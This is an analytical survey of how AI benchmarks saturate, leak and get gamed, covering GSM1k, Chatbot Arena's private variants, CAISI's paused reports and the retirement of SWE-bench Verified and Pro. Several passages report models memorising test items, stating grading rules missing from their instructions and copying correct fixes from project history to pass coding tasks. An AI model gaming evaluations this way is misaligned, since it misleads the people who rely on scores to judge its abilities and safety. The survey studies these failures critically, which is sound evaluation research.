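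A statistician would normally divide by n in the first step rather than by its square root. The standard error would then be 0.0044, the same 2-point gap would be 4.5 standard errors wide, and the index would be nearly zero. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the results. When they tried n instead, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but 82% moved to a different one of the five saturation bands. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for judging whether a particular one is saturated.

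The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a task that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose organisers regularly update the questions, the index was 0.99, although the best models scored only about 79%.

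### Age, size and secrecy

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. In a model that included many features together, whether a benchmark was public or private made no reliable difference to saturation, while age and test size had the most consistent effects. The share of benchmarks with high or very high saturation rose from 43% of those released in the previous two years to 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

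The size effect comes partly from the formula, which gives larger tests a lower index even when the scores are the same. With scores of 90% and 88%, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 items, 0.82 for 10,000 and 0.13 for a million. Larger tests do separate models better, but the formula made the study almost certain to find a size effect.

The result for private benchmarks is weak because there were only four. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Comparing the index values is more sensitive than counting saturated benchmarks, but four cases are still too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy.

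There is nevertheless a good reason to expect private tests to saturate. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single test item separates the leading models as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models can already predict the item. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability. Secrecy keeps z low, but it does nothing to stop c from rising. Nobody can use a simple multiplication to rank today's best models, however well they hide it.

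Repeated scores can also cause overfitting without a leak, as ARC Prize's organisers feared. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that this can happen even if everyone acts in good faith.

Secrecy can still make a score more believable. Suppose the top five models all score about 98% on a public test and on a private one. The index is the same for both, but some of the models may be remembering answers on the public test. The private test is therefore better evidence that a model can do the task, even though neither test can rank the models. Akhtar and colleagues similarly consider saturation a problem only when it does not reflect mastery. They advise benchmark owners not to rely on secrecy alone, but also to use larger tests, refresh the questions and decide in advance when to retire a benchmark.

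### GSM1k, a hidden copy of a public test

A hidden replica measures gaming more directly. Researchers write a secret test that closely matches a public one and compare each model's scores on the two, as with the remade ImageNet test. A model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the replica.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test modelled on GSM8k, the set of roughly 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further quality check, they removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k. This left 1,205 problems.

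The comparison is only fair if the two tests are equally hard, which the two ImageNet tests may not have been. Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. People solved an average of 4.1 from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k.
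- They tested two older models that could not have trained on GSM8k. Both models had similar scores on the two tests.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the hidden test. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, whatever their size, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions word for word tended to fall further, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. That tendency accounted for only about a third of the variation in how the models ranked, so memorisation was probably not the whole explanation.

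Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models did well on both tests because they could reason well enough not to need memorised answers. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have protected just that model from contamination. If they are right, a public test can overstate a weak model's ability much more than a strong one's, which distorts comparisons between them.

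Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it. They had to send the questions to companies to test commercial models, so they kept a few extra problems out of the test in case the rest leaked.

### Altered tasks and recited answers

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more recent evidence from coding agents. It uses MaxxBench, which changes either the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

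Both drops are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues found, but they are harder to interpret. Unlike a matched replica, an altered task may have a new requirement that makes it harder even for a programmer who has never seen the original. Familiarity with the original tasks may therefore explain only part of each drop.

The same paper also checks for memorised answers without a second test. It gives a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, a test question and lets it keep writing after it has answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if both the full question and its answer matched the test.

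Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the GSM8k test questions in this way, and 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. It copied a spelling mistake in one HumanEval problem. Two of the other three models tested reproduced less than 10% of HumanEval.

ERNIE averaged 85.2% over 20 benchmarks, the highest of the four models, and the next best averaged 80.0%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. That adjustment is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without seeing them first. But the method can also undercount leaked questions, because it misses any that a model has learned but doesn't write out exactly.

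ERNIE's lead also shows why a saturation index can't detect gaming. If one model has memorised a test and its rivals have not, it can outscore them, and the wider gap lowers the index. The benchmark then appears to separate models well, even though it is partly measuring which models trained on the answers.

### A simulation in which secrecy sometimes backfires

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a whole market might respond to private tests. The simulated market contains six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, several investors, a regulator and the media. Language models play the developers, investors and regulator. Over 40 simulated months, developers see benchmark scores, infer which skills earn credit, and decide what to invest in.

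Each developer's product has an ability level in each of six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these levels plus random error. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average of them, but the weights reflect what the customers need. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between the score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely matched what it tested.

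When every benchmark became private, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning) in all ten runs.

The simulation produces this result because it assumes that a private test's hidden questions reward a somewhat different mix of skills from the public ones. Dave and colleagues set the difference using the cosine between the two sets of skill weights, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. They aimed for a cosine of 0.85 when all the tests were private.

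In an invented example with only two skills, knowledge counts for 65% of a public medical test and reasoning for 35%. In the private version, knowledge counts for 37% and reasoning for 63%, so the cosine between the two sets of weights is about 0.85. Customers rate their satisfaction at 65 in every case.

| | Model better at reasoning | Model better at knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60 | 80 |
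| Reasoning | 80 | 60 |
| Public score | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Private score | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Gap with public test | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Gap with private test | 7.6 | 2.4 |

The private test gives the first model a higher score and the second a lower one, although neither model has changed. In the simulation, the benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers invest more in reasoning and their models resemble the one in the first column. Making Clinical Reasoning private shifts credit from knowledge to reasoning, so scores on it rise although customers are no better off.

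Dave and colleagues also ran a version of the simulation in which the private tests had the same weights as the public ones. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. They also scored the models' final abilities with both sets of weights, which reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from the assumption that private questions test different things. The simulation has no individual questions for a model to memorise. It combines memorisation with other differences between public and private tests in that single change of weights, so it can't show how much secrecy reduces contamination.

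Which benchmarks backfire also depends on the researchers' choices. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the simpler, rule-based version of the model. They chose the customers' needs themselves and did not test whether any real benchmark's hidden questions shift credit in this way. They present the results as hypotheses to test, not as predictions about the real market.

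A benchmark owner who hides some questions should probably check that the hidden questions measure the same skills as the public ones. Zhang and colleagues made a similar check when they matched GSM1k to GSM8k.

### Hiding the questions but publishing the procedures

Benchmark owners can publish some information and withhold the rest. Esposito and Zhang distinguish item-level transparency, which means revealing the questions in current use, from procedural transparency, which means revealing how the benchmark works: who governs it, who writes the questions, how the owner checks for contamination, and when it will retire old questions.

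In their model, a benchmark loses some of its validity each period and regains some through new questions:

next period's validity = (1 − rate of loss) × current validity + renewal

Publishing a benchmark's questions makes it lose validity faster, while publishing its procedures increases renewal by making the owner more accountable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benchmark starts with a validity of 100 and loses 10% per period if its questions are hidden or 30% if they are public. Renewal adds 5 points if the procedures are secret and 15 if they are open. After one period, validity is 105 with hidden questions and open procedures, 95 with hidden questions and secret procedures, and 85 with public questions and open procedures.

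Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of both effects without testing it. Their model also separates the two kinds of transparency too sharply. They acknowledge that developers can optimise for a test's format or scoring rule, but in their equations only publishing the questions makes gaming easier. In practice, knowing the format can be enough to game a test, as the doubts about ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. Publishing who wrote the questions is safer than publishing exactly how the benchmark awards marks.

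The argument for open procedures is strongest where the benchmark's owner has an interest in the result. Without outside checks, the owner could choose questions that favour a particular company, and keeping the questions secret would make this harder to discover.

### Artificial Analysis moves towards private tests

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score. For the first time, most of the index (60%) came from benchmarks with private questions or answers. The company had already given such tests more weight in September "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science test, because it was saturated.

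Artificial Analysis hides questions but publishes each benchmark's weight, number of tasks and scoring method, along with many of the instructions it gives to models and judges. For AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge, it also released a new public sample and adjusted it so that models perform similarly on the public and private questions. A lack of such matching causes problems in the simulation.

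The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version and 12 points behind in the new one. (Its developer had announced the weights but not yet released them.) Artificial Analysis changed both the tasks and their secrecy, so the wider gap may not mean that open-weight models had gained more from public questions. The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37% against the leader's 68%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63%. Neither test is private, so secrecy can't explain those gaps.

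The company also made some tests harder. It began its physics benchmark with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Removing questions that every model gets right spreads the scores out whether or not the remaining questions are secret.

The coding results hint more strongly at gaming. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, with 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. An automated judge found that the model stated grading rules missing from its instructions in nine of them, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. The two coding tests differ in more than secrecy, so comparing them can't show how many of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67 points came from familiarity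 with Terminal-Bench, but a hidden replica of Terminal-Bench could.

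## Chatbot Arena scores that developers saw and the public did not

The operators of Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes, withheld some scores from the public. Developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model, see how each one scored and release the one they liked best, but the public saw only the released model's score. Unlike Artificial Analysis, which hides questions from developers, Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to hide because its users write new ones every day.

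### How votes become a ranking

An academic group called LMSYS started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Its operators later took the name LMArena and now call it Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle.

Simply counting wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π, and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The chance that model i beats model j is

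π_i / (π_i + π_j)

so a model with a strength of 3 should win 75% of its battles against a model with a strength of 1. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they have in common. The leaderboard converts strengths into points, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51%.

Small leads can easily be due to chance. If a model faces opponents of about equal strength and ties are ignored, a score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 8 after 2,000.

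### Private tests before a release

The policy that LMSYS (2024) published limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Developers could still test unreleased models under codenames. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes what happened to these models:

1. The operators added the model to the site without showing users its identity.
2. They kept it there until its score stabilised or the developer withdrew it.
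3. They sent the developer the score privately, along with up to 20% of the votes.
4. They removed the model from the site.

LMArena argued that these tests helped companies learn what to release and gave the public an early chance to try new models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers used this arrangement. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find private models, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Models can answer that question wrongly, so the counts of private models are approximate.

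The researchers attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it took second place.

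That model differed from the one Meta let people download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

### The best of 27 variants

If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their scores would still have differed by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. With 2,000 votes for each variant, the standard error is about 8 points, so the top scorer would look about 16 points better than it was.

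This advantage shrinks if the chosen model keeps receiving votes. After 2,000 more votes, the expected error falls to 8 points if the operators pool them with the old ones, and to zero if they count only the new ones.

In practice, variants differ in quality. If τ is the standard deviation of their true scores and σ is the standard error from voting, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). The best of 27 is still about two of these standard deviations above the average, but only a fraction of its lead, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is real. With σ at 8 points, this gives:

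| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected lead of the top scorer over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 | 34 | 26 | 8 |

More votes remove the part of a variant's lead that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from the site's users preferring its answers. Users may prefer those answers because they are more useful, or because their tone appeals to someone quickly comparing two replies. Choosing the highest-scoring variant rewards both qualities.

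Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their paper gives inconsistent results. A summary puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores behind the 100-point figure, and puts the actual effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require observed scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is possible only if the variants differ substantially.

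LMArena added that any larger boost must come from real improvements, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if users' votes measure quality well, but otherwise private testing also helps developers find the model that best exploits the difference between votes and quality.

### Submitting the same model twice

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

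LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than normal statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so publishing the higher one would overstate the model's quality by about 6 points on average. The gap between the two larger models was just over twice its standard error, which suggests that at least some of it was real. With only one pair of each kind, the experiment shows that the advantage exists but not how big it usually is.

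### Who received the users' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt users send to that model, and more variants bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, counting both kinds together. That largely agrees with the researchers' figures for the two kinds, which add up to 38.6%.

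The operators also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That motive is reasonable, but the practice still gives more data to companies that are already ahead.

To estimate how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. Another AI model compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

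| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Chatbot Arena. But a model could become much better at answering open-ended questions without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test, so some of the improvement may be useful elsewhere.

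LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would do better on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those from the site's human votes, but that correlation might weaken once developers train on similar prompts, as Goodhart's law would predict. Better evidence that old prompts would help on the live site is that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. An advantage on the live site is therefore likely, but the doubling was measured only on ArenaHard.

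### Was private testing a secret privilege?

The paper called private testing of many variants an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

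The rules for testing unreleased models were public, but they apparently had not made clear that developers could test several variants. LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" this. The evidence shows that companies used the option very unequally, and some may not have known they had it, but it doesn't show that LMArena turned smaller developers away.

The operators also said that developers could not simply report their highest score, because Chatbot Arena published a score only for the model that the developer released. As Willison objected, this policy leaves the incentive to game the ranking in place. A company can't advertise one model's score and release another, but it can still release whichever model scored highest.

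### What Arena changed

After the paper appeared, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. LMArena also agreed to show which models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators listed only 47 as retired.

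Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, is stricter about what a developer releases (Arena, 2026). The developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. A pre-release score stays preliminary until the model is public. These rules address what Meta did with Llama 4. However, developers can still test several private variants and receive the results privately, after at least 1,000 votes according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

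Arena now also shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold, given the confidence intervals. This discourages readers from making too much of small gaps. But if a developer chose a model for its high score, the whole interval will tend to be too high until enough new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to do more, by publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. In the example with equally good variants, a developer choosing from three instead of 27 would gain about 7 points from luck on average, down from 16, provided it could not keep replacing variants with new ones.

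### Hiding a score from the audience but not the developer

Chatbot Arena hid the scores of private variants from the public but showed them all to developers, so the secrecy did nothing to reduce the pressure to optimize for them. Kaggle, by contrast, hides the deciding score from the contestants themselves.

It also makes the published score harder to interpret. A reader can't tell whether a model scored 1,400 on its only attempt or was the best of 27 variants. If the operators published all 27 scores, readers could make some allowance for luck, and a developer would gain less from submitting many similar variants. Alternatively, the operators could withhold each score from the developer until the model is released. That would stop developers from choosing a variant by its score, but they would lose the early feedback that LMArena considers the main benefit of private testing.

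### The US government stops publishing test results

In June 2026, the US government also withheld test results from the public, for national security reasons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests AI models, often before their release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

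Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

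Developers probably still received at least some results. The reported pause applied to public reports, and NIST had said in May that its agreements with developers supported "information-sharing" and voluntary product improvements. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and tells agencies to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't mention CAISI or guarantee that developers will see every result. The agreements might have settled the question, but the Commerce Department removed a section about them from its website in May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

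Some public reporting continued despite the pause. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes assessments of three Chinese models after the order, but none of an American developer's model. The list also has few assessments of American models from earlier years, so their absence after the order is weak evidence of a change. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. For the strongest American models, its text gives only a combined average of 28.5 steps.

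Hiding the results from the public can keep attackers from learning which model would help them most, even when developers see everything. But it doesn't stop developers from optimizing for the tests, and it makes their safety claims harder for outsiders to check. In a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator argued that CAISI's published work helps other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had reportedly also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a decision that fear of cyberattacks would not obviously justify.

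## OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test it had helped create, because it thought the scores no longer measured programming ability. It urged other developers to stop reporting them too. OpenAI gave up the metric altogether, whereas CAISI's reported pause kept test results from the public while testing continued.

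### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts with a real problem reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The problems come from 12 open-source projects, whose programmers have already fixed them. A model gets the original report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem.

Unit tests, short programs that each check one thing the software should do, then grade the result. The model never sees these tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of them. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the programmers' own fix is in place. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, and check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both groups.

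The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work. In one task, the report was about a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of the three found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many as possible that would take a person over an hour. GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original one.

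OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers came to report the score routinely when they launched frontier models. OpenAI also used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions as well as publicity. OpenAI warned from the start that models had probably been trained on some of the tasks, because the problems and their fixes were public.

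### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks were causing the slowdown. A saturation index like that of Akhtar and colleagues cannot show this.

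It ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on one way of writing the fix. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
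- In 26, the tests covered things that the description left out. One set checked the repair of three separate problems when the task described only one.
- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more. The effect of the faulty tasks grew as models improved. Those 82 could account for at most a quarter of the 334 tasks GPT-4o failed in 2024, but up to 86% of the about 95 tasks failed by a model that scores 80.9%.

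OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The check worked as follows:

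1. GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the original fix and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to recall details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared.
4. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote out details of both the description and the fix. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks the models could reproduce. The check therefore shows that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to its score.

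Faulty tests lower a model's score, while remembered answers raise it. Later results suggest that models could pass many of the faulty tasks. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so it failed only about 23 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty, the model must have passed the other 59 or so. It may have remembered or guessed the unstated requirements, and some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

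### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The same contamination check had found fewer and milder cases on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Developers were already competing on SWE-bench Pro. In December 2025, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.2-Codex with a leading score of 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 57.7%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

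In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code examined each of these several times, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and their review identified 249 as broken.

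Pro shared many of Verified's faults, but some of its tests were also so weak that incomplete fixes passed. The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 tasks. The first review left only 531 tasks without a known fault, so the model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. That review found weak tests in only about 30 tasks, so the model must also have passed some with other faults.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro. In R&D World's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on it, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Mythos 5 80.3%. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, for a different reason. Some models had copied the correct fix from the project's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE,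 GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73.

### What developers report now

OpenAI's decision did not stop other developers from reporting Verified scores. Anthropic still reported them in June, and the contents page of its July report on Claude Opus 5 lists both Verified and Pro. By November, the main table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page included neither.

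*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) had proposed a way to retire a benchmark for everyone at once. The European Union's AI Office would publish a list of retired safety benchmarks, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation. The paper argues that developers won't retire benchmarks voluntarily, since they have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look superior.

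OpenAI named no successor to Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported several other coding benchmarks, along with private tasks of the company's own. Successive launches therefore have few scores in common:

| Date | Model | Selected coding scores |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro 56.4%, Terminal-Bench 2.0 64% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | SWE-bench Verified 95.5%, SWE-bench Pro 80.3%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 88.0% |
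| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0 57.9%, DeepSWE v1.1 74.1%, FrontierCode 1.1 Main 53.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 49.1%, FrontierSWE v2 69.9% |

A reader who ignored the version numbers would think OpenAI's models had become worse at Terminal-Bench between December and September. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierCode score fell from 53.3% in September to 42.8% in Anthropic's November table because the benchmark had changed. Readers can still compare current models, but it has become much harder to tell how fast models are improving.

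Testing the same models on the old and new benchmarks can repair some of this damage. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives Pro results for models going back to GPT-4o. Anthropic also helped by continuing to use Verified. Four Claude models in R&D World's table have scores on both benchmarks and rank in the same order on each. The table lists GPT-5.5's Verified score as "NA".

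OpenAI kept reporting results on an older benchmark, ExploitBench, when it tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. It was concerned that models might have seen the benchmark's vulnerabilities, so it also built and reported a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39.0% on the new one. The new vulnerabilities may also have been harder, so the gap may not be due to contamination alone.

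### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

In March 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, retired its entire Open LLM Leaderboard. It had created the leaderboard because developers often published scores without the code behind them, or used whichever set-up suited their model best. The leaderboard tested every model in the same way, as Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains. When scores levelled off, Hugging Face had switched to six other benchmarks in June 2024.

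Hugging Face tried to repair its Open LLM Leaderboard before giving up on it. In February 2025, it found that the software marking one mathematics benchmark had rejected some correct answers because of their format. It rescored 3,751 submissions, and some models moved more than 200 places, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

The leaderboard closed a month later, with 4,576 models on its second version. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the creators closed it because models were improving at reasoning and at acting as agents, and the six benchmarks did not test these abilities. Better marking would not have made the benchmarks test them.

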